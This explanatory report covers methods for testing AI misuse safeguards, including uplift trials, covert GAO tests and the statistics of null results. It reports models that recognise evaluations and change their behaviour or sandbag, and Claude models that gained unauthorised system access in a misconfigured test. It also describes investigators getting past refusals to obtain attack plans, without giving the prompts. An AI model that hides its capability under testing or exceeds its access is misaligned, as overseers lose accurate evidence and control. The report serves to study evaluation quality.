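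The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Some datasets contained only malicious prompts and others only harmless ones, so a clue such as email formatting could reveal whether a prompt was malicious. This was only part of the explanation, because Fomin found a gap of 12.5 points even among datasets with both kinds. Several standard techniques for reducing reliance on such clues failed to close the gap.

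All the prompts came from published datasets, so the study cannot show how these classifiers would perform on live misuse. A developer can still copy the method by setting aside every example from one source or one misuse pathway while building a safeguard, then testing the safeguard on those examples.

### Refusal rates and single prompts

Realistic prompts are of little use if the scoring rule measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) treats a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Refusal is only one way of making harm less likely. In Anthropic's main example, which Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but fail people who need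 help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to answer legitimate requests but withhold the operational details that would enable harm.

The objection applies to misuse too. Suppose one system refuses 95 of 100 requests from a fraudster and answers the other 5 with ready-to-use scripts. Another refuses 60 and answers the other 40 with advice found on any bank's website. The first has the higher refusal rate, but it is the only one that helped the fraudster. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. The argument is sound, though Anthropic sells a chatbot and so has a commercial reason to dislike a standard that rewards refusals.

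Anthropic objects to single-prompt tests on the grounds that people extract harmful information gradually, so a good reply to the first message doesn't guarantee a good reply to the fifth. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. In Anthropic's example of a romance scam, each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal an intention to target vulnerable people.

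Under this rule, longer conversations fail more often. If each reply has an independent 2 per cent chance of being inappropriate, a model fails about 10 per cent of five-reply conversations and 33 per cent of twenty-reply ones. A developer should therefore compare two models over the same number of replies, or report how soon each one fails.

Experimental evidence supports the objection. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, tested AI agents built on several leading models in 176 harmful scenarios, as Petersen reports in the university's article *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*. The agents completed harmful tasks more often over several exchanges than in single-prompt tests, about twice as often for some models. The simulated attacker also planned ahead and adapted its requests, so the difference reflects a more skilful attacker as well as a longer conversation.

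A test confined to one session, even a long one, may not resemble real misuse. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Such a test leaves out the help that attackers get from carrying work over between sessions, which makes the risk look too low. It also leaves out monitoring that connects requests across sessions, which makes the risk look too high.

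Anthropic also recommends that developers involve subject experts, who can identify realistic situations, and use new and varied questions, because a model may recognise old ones from its training. It also warns about AI graders. According to Business Standard, they may score longer answers higher, or rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning. Longer and more realistic conversations give graders more chances to make these mistakes. In Ryan's summary, Anthropic's three priorities for developers are to define what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty.

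### Language, tools and files

The evidence on language is mixed. In Gaikwad's experiment, translating requests out of English led to unsafe answers, but the EPFL team found very similar rates of harmful task completion in all seven languages it tested. The EPFL team had expected a difference because earlier research found that translation could weaken safeguards. Both results could be right, since Gaikwad tested a single small model's replies to individual requests, while the EPFL team tested agents carrying out tasks. Neither result is enough to predict how another developer's system will behave.

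An English-only test can also overstate the risk if the system is less capable in the misuser's language. The threat model should determine which languages to test. A scammer in Cambodia, for example, might write instructions in Khmer and want messages in English, so neither an all-Khmer nor an all-English test would match that use.

Misusers also bring their own material. A fraudster may have a list of stolen phone numbers or months of a victim's messages. A test that supplies only a one-line description of the victim will understate how convincing the system's replies could be. Testers make the opposite error when they supply clean, well-organised files that a real misuser would have had to assemble.

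Removing tools from a test usually makes the system look less useful than it is, but giving a model real tools can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for testing, and a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. Anthropic later paused many tests with internet access, according to Ryan. That was a reasonable precaution, but a developer that removes a tool for safety should record the restriction in the coverage table and estimate how much the tool would have helped.

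Added realism also makes results less consistent. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that each step from testing a model to testing a system to testing several interacting agents adds more sources of variation. A search engine may return different pages tomorrow, and one different page can change everything the agent does next. The developer then has to repeat the test more times to detect the same change in risk.

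### Effort, accounts and versions

The number of attempts can decide a test's result. If each attempt to get harmful help has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 14 per cent in five attempts and 95 per cent in 100. A test with five attempts would greatly understate what someone could achieve over a weekend, while a month of work by a team of experts with full knowledge of the safeguards might overstate it. Developers should explain why they chose a particular level of effort. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually not explaining why they think their results indicate safety.

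The type of account matters because the same model can behave differently depending on how people access it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives an example from independent tests of Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screened every prompt for certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts instead. Through the API, the connection that programmers use, flagged prompts were refused unless the evaluator had set up a fallback. Most evaluators used the API, so the refusal rates they measured would be higher than those app users would see. Evaluators who used Claude Code, one of the apps, had to search its logs to find out which model had answered.

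Some customers also get weaker safeguards. thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two products are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal test of Fable is therefore weak evidence about what a misuser with access to Mythos could do. Testers should record which product they used, whether the developer had verified the account's owner, and whether the developer would have banned an ordinary customer for the same requests.

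The last condition is that the tested version is the one people can use. According to thezvi, the evaluation organisation METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing that version would overstate what the released model can do. If a developer improved a model after the test, the results would understate its capability. The safest way to test for misuse is to measure capability without safeguards, then repeat the safeguard tests on the final version with every filter and account rule that customers will meet. A later change to a filter makes the safeguard results out of date, even if the model stays the same.

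### Evaluation awareness

A realistic test can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and that it acknowledged its methods for measuring this are imperfect.

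The risk report discusses models' ability to recognise tests in connection with models that work against their developer, but this ability could also distort misuse tests. A model that recognises a safeguard test might refuse requests that it would answer for a customer. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the risk look too low. The risk could also look too high if a model gave harmful help because it had worked out that the victim was imaginary.

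Many of the mismatches already described, such as overtly criminal wording, an empty mailbox or a company with a one-page website, could reveal a test to the model. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has tried to make its scenarios more convincing by basing some of them on real internal transcripts and adding realistic infrastructure. Anthropic does not regard this as sufficient on its own, and plans to keep other lines of argument for its safety claims. A developer could make misuse tests more realistic in a similar way, by starting from the conversations of banned accounts with personal details removed.

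### A paired check

A developer can measure how much realism matters for its own tests by running the same tasks in two forms:

1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the existing suite, keeping only one from each group of near-copies.
2. Write a more realistic form of each, with the same harmful aim and the same information at stake.
3. Have someone else confirm that the aim has not changed.
4. Run both forms on the same version of the system, with the same settings.
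5. Mix up the answers and have graders score them without knowing which form each came from. If the form is obvious from the conversation, show the graders only the help that the system gave.
6. Count the tasks on which the two forms disagree.

Suppose 6 tasks produce a harmful answer only in the original form and 28 only in the realistic form. The full results might be:

| | Harmful in realistic form | Not harmful in realistic form | Total |
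|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in original form | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Not harmful in original form | 28 | 156 | 184 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

The original form gives a harmful-response rate of 8 per cent and the realistic form 19 per cent. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, shows whether chance could easily explain the difference. It ignores the 166 tasks on which the forms agree. If the form made no difference, the 34 disagreements should divide about equally, with 17 on each side. The statistic measures how far they depart from that:

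(28 − 6)² ÷ (28 + 6) = 484 ÷ 34 ≈ 14.2

A value above 3.84 is usually considered unlikely to be chance, because if the two forms were equally likely to produce harmful responses, a value that high would occur only about 5 per cent of the time. Under the same assumption, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 6 would occur about once in 5,000 checks. The developer can therefore conclude that the original form understates harmful responses on tasks of this kind. The best estimate of the shortfall is 11 percentage points (22 ÷ 200), with a 95 per cent range of about 5.5 to 16.5.

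The statistic doesn't show which change made the difference. If the realistic form had milder wording, more exchanges and an attached file, any of these could be responsible, and the developer can find out by changing one at a time. The statistic also doesn't show that real misusers would meet a rate of 19 per cent, because the realistic form is still a test, and the model may recognise both forms as tests.

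Some disagreements are due to chance, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Running the tasks twice in their original form shows how many disagreements to expect from chance. If those two runs also disagree on about 12 tasks, 6 each way, then chance alone could explain the 6 tasks that were harmful only in the original form.

The two forms may differ even if the statistic is low. With 3 disagreements one way and 7 the other, the statistic would be 1.6, but the realistic form could still have a harmful-response rate about 5 percentage points higher. That difference might matter a great deal for a harm that kills people. The developer should decide beforehand how large a difference it will tolerate and choose the number of tasks accordingly.

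### When an artificial test is enough

Artificial tests are cheap, and anyone can repeat them and compare the results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on how well they refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with one from Artificial Analysis, which tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. If each developer used its own realistic conversations instead, a customer comparing two models could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or the tests.

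Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, defends artificial tests from a biochemist's point of view. She argues that laboratory experiments are also artificial, but are valuable as long as scientists limit their claims to what they measured. In her example, a model can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that it could help someone work out why a real experiment had failed, although the two abilities may overlap.

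An artificial test is enough when the conclusion doesn't depend on the missing realism. If a system gives usable instructions in response to openly criminal requests, the developer knows it has a problem to fix. A simple test can also show whether an update has damaged a safeguard, and small changes are easier to detect because the test is the same each time. In a capability test, artificial conditions may even favour the system. If it fails a step with its safeguards removed and with perfect materials and expert help available, a novice working under worse conditions will probably fail there too.

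Comparisons between models need more care, because the ranking can change when the requests are realistic. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of artificial requests and another to 5 per cent. If the first model's safety training mainly used overtly harmful wording, the figures for realistic requests might be 30 and 12 per cent. Cautious customers who saw only the artificial scores would then choose the worse model.

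A developer can combine the two approaches by running thousands of artificial tasks and a paired check on a random 200 of them. If the harmful-response rate on the full suite is 8 per cent and the paired check shows that artificial tasks understate the rate by 11 points, 19 per cent is a better estimate. The correction applies only to that system and that type of task. The developer should repeat the paired check after retraining the model, adding a tool or changing a filter, because any of these could change the results for one form of the task but not the other.

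## Testing whole pathways with human participants and covert accounts

Testing each step separately, even realistically, does not show how far someone would get by working through the steps in order. In the fraud example, the separate success rates imply that the invented group gets past the first three steps in 7.2 per cent of attempts without AI and 21.6 per cent with the assistant's voice feature. If people then carried out all three steps with the assistant and only 12 per cent succeeded, something would have gone wrong between the steps, such as poor research spoiling the calls. If 30 per cent succeeded, the assistant would be helping in a way that no single-step test had measured, perhaps by coordinating the work.

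Single-step tests also tend to leave out the user. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the 322-question virology test mentioned earlier, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices using language models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. The novices may have used older models, but the gap still suggests that they often failed to get a right answer from the model or to recognise one.

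Assessors can test longer stretches of a pathway in two main ways. A human uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI system. In a covert test, investigators pose as ordinary customers and try to get harmful help from the deployed system without telling its developer.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But one of the trial's authors wrote for METR (2026) that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

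For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together model how someone makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of these tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

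The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured the models' capability rather than their safeguards. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one later. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Completed the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
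|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent range of 0.24 to 2.62. On this outcome alone, AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

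Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) They estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that AI raised the success rate at all.

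### What the trial does and does not rule out

The interval makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, so assessors should not assume that mid-2025 models made novices five times as likely to complete each laboratory task. The models may still have helped. Success was so rare that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

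Small gains can also accumulate. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three (1.42³ ≈ 2.9). In this trial, the pooled model's estimate of the ratio for the whole core sequence was only 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35, so there is no sign that the gains compounded. But the trial left out several steps of a real pathway. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and a mistake in assembling DNA did not spoil their attempt to produce a virus, because the researchers supplied correct DNA for that task. The completion rates are therefore probably too high for a novice who has to do every step alone, although a novice who could keep trying for a year would probably do better than they suggest.

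The AI group did get further, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, which did meet the standard. But excluding people who dropped out can unbalance groups that were equal at the start, so the comparison of all participants is more trustworthy.

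The experts the researchers consulted misjudged which tasks were hard. They expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than they expected. An assessor who relies on expert opinion to find the bottleneck could therefore test the wrong step.

Part of the difficulty was bad advice from the models, which often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about equally often. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent, according to Homeland Security Newswire. They suggest that a lack of hands-on skill was therefore not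 the only obstacle. This matters for later systems because better models may remove wrong advice faster than they can teach manual skill. The estimate of 1.42 describes what novices could do with the models of that summer, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst case.

Asking participants whether AI helped would have been a poor substitute for comparing people with and without it. Between weeks two and eight, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it began to find it less helpful. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model.

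### Trials with newer models and other comparisons

Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. In the newer trials, people answer questions or write plans instead. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked people with little training in the relevant science to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The plans covered more stages than the laboratory trial, from obtaining resources to avoiding the authorities, but participants did not carry them out. Some participants had a pre-release model from the start, and others had a search engine. Experts graded each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing who had used the model.

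Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift, meaning a statistically significant improvement of meaningful size, only for radiological plans. Experts sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's in other fields too. Expert-level instructions alone therefore do not establish uplift, because people with a search engine may produce plans that are nearly as good.

In the study, some participants also wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Unlike the laboratory trial, this imitates a misuser who already has a plan. But no group revised its plans with only a search engine, so any improvement on the second day could be partly due to the extra time. Adding such a group would control for this.

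Computer-based tasks have produced much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific backgrounds did programming tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Accuracy and task completion are different measures, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that computer-based tests can greatly overstate how much AI helps with physical work. Such tests leave out much less when the misuse is fraud or hacking, because most of the pathway takes place on a computer.

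The result also depends on what the comparison group uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Reflection compared a pre-release version of its model Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus without knowing which model they were using. They did no laboratory work. The trial was small and its results were not statistically significant, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

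Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would add to what misusers already have, but it cannot show how much either model helps compared with a search engine. If every developer compared its model only with the latest rival, each could find no added risk while the help available to novices kept growing. Adding a third group with only a search engine would reveal that growth.

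### Emails to older volunteers

Whether a fraud succeeds often depends on how the victim reacts, so testing the pathway requires sending the messages to people. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 older people through two seniors' organisations in California. The volunteers agreed to take part in a behavioural study about emails, and each received one to three deceptive messages written by AI models. Anyone who clicked a link went straight to a page explaining the study.

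Of the 108 people, 12 (11 per cent) clicked. The researchers sent 268 emails, so about one email in 22 led to a click. Heiding and Lermen describe the people who clicked as "compromised", but none lost money or gave away a password in the study. The result covers making contact and perhaps the start of persuasion, so 11 per cent doesn't measure the share of people a fraudster could rob. The volunteers may also have been unusually cautious, because they knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days.

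The study cannot measure uplift because no group received emails written by people. An earlier experiment with comparison groups, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), found that people clicked on 12 per cent of the control emails, 54 per cent of those by human experts, 54 per cent of those by AI and 56 per cent of those by AI with human help. AI would therefore save an expert fraudster work without producing more clicks per email, but a fraudster who writes badly could gain much more. The 54 per cent and 11 per cent figures come from different people and different emails, so comparing them reveals little about AI.

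An ethics board approved the study of older volunteers, and all the volunteers consented. The need for approval and consent limits how much of the pathway such a study can test. Researchers can measure clicks, or perhaps transfers of play money, but they can't take someone's savings to test the last step.

### The GAO covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested deployed systems from the outside. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers the four most-used AI platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026. They randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid.

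The investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but bypassed them every time. Within 12 hours of testing, each platform had supplied information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO based that judgement on research, site visits and interviews with experts. It withheld the prompts, the methods and the name of the platform that produced each result.

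GAO called the plans "largely viable", but some outputs contained errors and the investigators did not test every instruction, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. A plan's viability therefore doesn't show how much the AI contributed to it.

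Covert accounts are useful because the developer cannot treat them differently from other customers' accounts, and because they can show how monitoring works in practice. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and IBTimes UK reports that GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A developer would not learn these things from testers whose accounts are exempt from bans.

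The study tested each platform only once, with one scenario. Another team might have failed, or might have succeeded within an hour. Random assignment kept GAO from choosing which company got which scenario, but the platforms still can't be compared because any difference between two of them might be due to the scenario. No one attempted the same planning with only a search engine, so the study could not measure uplift.

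GAO also lacks a failure rate, the share of separate attempts in which a user gives up without getting what they wanted. The closest figures come from Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. He described more than 300 prompts. According to one of the companies, about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. But these prompts were part of one continuing effort, and an investigator can be refused hundreds of times and still succeed if a few answers contain what they need.

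The tests show that a determined and capable team could get past each of the four platforms' safeguards, as they stood that spring, in less than 12 hours. This refutes any claim that the safeguards reliably stopped such people. The tests don't establish how often less skilled users would succeed, or how much more the platforms would help them than other sources would.

### How the companies replied

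GAO printed written responses from all four companies. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, and that it said it took the finding seriously. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison without AI, so it had not measured uplift, and that platforms given different scenarios could not be compared. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests didn't support comparisons between platforms. It accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside its scope. Anthropic's objection is sound, but it concerns how much the AI's help would benefit an attacker and does not undermine the finding about safeguards.

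Anthropic also said it could not verify the findings and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards, according to a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO could share such detail without publishing it. Its established practice is to brief the organisation it tested after a covert operation, and its investigators may also suggest remedies, according to *Investigative Operations*.

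OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer answers. It asked GAO to clarify which details came from ChatGPT and which from investigators or outside research, which was reasonable given how the investigators assembled the plans. OpenAI also reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said that the model generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. It said that three of the original responses fell short of its policies and that the new model refused the requests that had led to them.

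If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's responses broke OpenAI's own rules in a test where GAO still got what it wanted. A low rate of bad responses is therefore little reassurance about a persistent user. Nobody outside OpenAI verified the replay's result, and a replay is weaker evidence than a new covert test because a real user would change the next request after a refusal.

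Google said that the tests involved earlier models and that its policies forbid dangerous uses. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said it had since improved every layer of its technology. It also said that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that the paid US accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. The results may therefore overstate what someone with a free account could get. But an attacker in the United States could also pay for an account, so GAO's choice was realistic for attacks inside the country. The companies may well have improved their safeguards, but only another test could show whether the improvements would have stopped GAO's investigators.

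### Choosing between the designs

The 153 participants in the laboratory trial spent about 22,600 hours in sessions, averaging 37 four-hour sessions each. GAO's investigators needed less than 48 hours of testing to get results from all four platforms, though the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to AP. The costs in the table are rough judgements because the studies do not give comparable budgets.

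| Design | Cost | Delay | Main ethical limit | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uplift trial | Very high | Eight weeks of sessions, then six months to publication | Participants must work on harmless substitutes | AI changes novices' success at physical tasks by a certain amount |
| Planning uplift trial | Medium, mostly for expert graders | Weeks to months | Participants produce dangerous plans that need secure storage | AI improves plans by a certain amount, in experts' judgement |
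| Messages to volunteers | Low | Weeks to months | Researchers deceive people and must stop before real loss | A certain share of recipients respond |
| Covert test | Low per attempt, plus expert checking | Hours to test, but months to check and publish in GAO's case | Investigators deceive the developer and obtain dangerous information | A determined user can get past the deployed safeguards |

An assessor should choose an uplift trial when a release depends on the claim that the system adds little to what people can already do. If physical skill could be the bottleneck, at least some of the trials must take place in a laboratory. Running a trial for every release would be impractical, because developers can release new models before the results are ready. Two new models came out during Hong and colleagues' eight-week study. A developer can instead run the trial once with its most capable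 model and give that model the single-step tests as well. If a later model scores about the same on those tests, the trial is still a reasonable guide. A much higher score would be a reason to repeat the trial.

If the system fails at the bottleneck step even with expert help and no safeguards, the developer usually doesn't need to pay for a trial. A planning trial is a cheaper way to check whether a laboratory trial is worth running. Its graders can miss wrong instructions that look right, so a finding of no uplift at this stage should carry more weight if the graders have done the practical work themselves.

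A covert test is the better choice when a release depends on the claim that safeguards will stop misusers. To improve on GAO's design, an assessor could have several people separately try each scenario on every platform within a fixed time limit, and count the failed attempts. The count matters because a safeguard that stops nine people in ten is much better than one that stops none, even though both would fail a test that measures only whether anyone can get through. The assessor should also log where each part of a plan came from, which would settle the kind of question OpenAI raised.

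Covert testing has its own ethical problems. The tester creates dangerous material, and publishing the results may encourage imitators. Walsh told Cybernews that GAO held a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release its findings. An independent researcher without GAO's official standing might also break a platform's rules. Such a researcher should get legal advice and decide before starting what to withhold and when to stop.

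An assessor can combine the two designs if the decision depends on both uplift and safeguards. For the invented fraud, researchers could recruit 100 people with ordinary computer skills and randomly give half of them normal customer accounts on the assistant, leaving the other half with a search engine and a telephone. Participants would call volunteers who had agreed to receive deceptive calls at some point in the next two months and who each held a balance of play money. The researchers would record how much each caller obtained, where each failed attempt ended, and whether the developer noticed and closed the account. That would test the first three steps together with the real safeguards in place, but it would require deceiving consenting volunteers for a few weeks. For attacks that could kill many people, recruiting 50 members of the public to seek dangerous information would be irresponsible.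 The assessor would have to use a few vetted specialists for the covert attempts and harmless substitute tasks for the uplift trial.

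## Working out how much a clean result proves

Few misuse pathways will ever be tested in a trial with human participants, so most release decisions rely on cheaper tests. Many of these tests produce a null result, and how much that proves depends first on how many requests the test included.

Suppose the system responds harmfully to a share *p* of requests of one kind, and each request is an independent trial. The chance that one response is harmless is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* responses are harmless is:

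(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for several true rates, using figures from Kaur. AdvBench has 520 requests, and the largest of the eight public test sets she reviewed has 2,100.

| True rate of harmful responses | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
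| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a model responds harmfully to 1 in 100,000 requests, a test with 520 requests will almost always find no harmful responses. Yet ten million such requests from the public would produce about 100.

To find the highest rate that a null result leaves plausible, we can look for the rate at which a null result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

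(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about 3 and the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. For 520 requests, the exact bound is 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174. A system with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. The chance that the rate is below 0.57 per cent also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

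### How far a null result should change someone's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. For a null result, it is:

chance of a null result if the risk is high ÷ chance of a null result if the risk is acceptable

Multiplying the odds that the risk is high by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a decision-maker thinks it equally likely that a system's harmful-response rate is 1 per cent, which would be too high, or 0.5 per cent, which would be acceptable. A null result from 520 requests has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. The same test provides less evidence about rarer harms. If the rates were 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the ratio would be 0.77 and the probability would fall only to 44 per cent.

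Kaur uses this ratio to separate the harm rates that a test can certify from those it can't. To shift the odds by a factor *k*, the test needs roughly this many requests:

*n* ≈ ln *k* ÷ (*p* × (1 − *r*))

Here *p* is the rate that would be too high, and *r* is the acceptable rate as a fraction of *p*. If *r* is one half, a clean result must cover 458 requests to shift the odds tenfold when *p* is 1 per cent, and 46,049 when *p* is 1 in 10,000. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent requests. With that many, a clean result can halve the odds only if *p* is at least 0.000014, or about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, she argues, developers should stop asking for bigger test sets and rely on other evidence.

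The boundary depends on how large a shift in the odds the decision requires. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the null result must shift them by a factor of 100, and the boundary rises to about 1 in 11,000.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company that might benefit if developers paid for other kinds of testing. But the mathematics is elementary, as she says, and anyone can check it by hand. The ceiling of 100,000 requests is more debatable, since automated requests are cheap. Raising it to a million would lower the boundary tenfold, but only if all the requests were independent.

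Her analysis also shows that one harmful response is not always stronger evidence than a null result. With 520 requests, a rate of 1 per cent should produce about five harmful responses and a rate of 0.5 per cent between two and three. A single harmful response therefore favours the lower rate, though less strongly than none would. For rates below about 1 in 750, one harmful response is stronger evidence than a null result. Whatever the rate, a harmful response that testers can reproduce also proves that the system can give it, however many other requests it refuses.

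### Similar requests and repeated answers

Requests in a test set are seldom independent, because writers often produce near-copies from templates. The design effect is a standard correction for this:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of requests in a cluster of similar ones, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between responses within a cluster. A correlation of 0 means the responses are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. With clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Dividing 520 by 1.9 gives an effective sample of 274, and the upper bound rises to about 1.1 per cent. With clusters of 25, the effective sample would be 153. These adjusted bounds are approximate, so Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the original count alongside one from a statistical model of the clusters.

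Asking for several responses to each request creates another kind of cluster. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which testers took five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts as producing harmful output. That is 1.2 per cent of prompts, with a 95 per cent range of 0.33 to 3.09. But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the share of harmful responses could be from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent.

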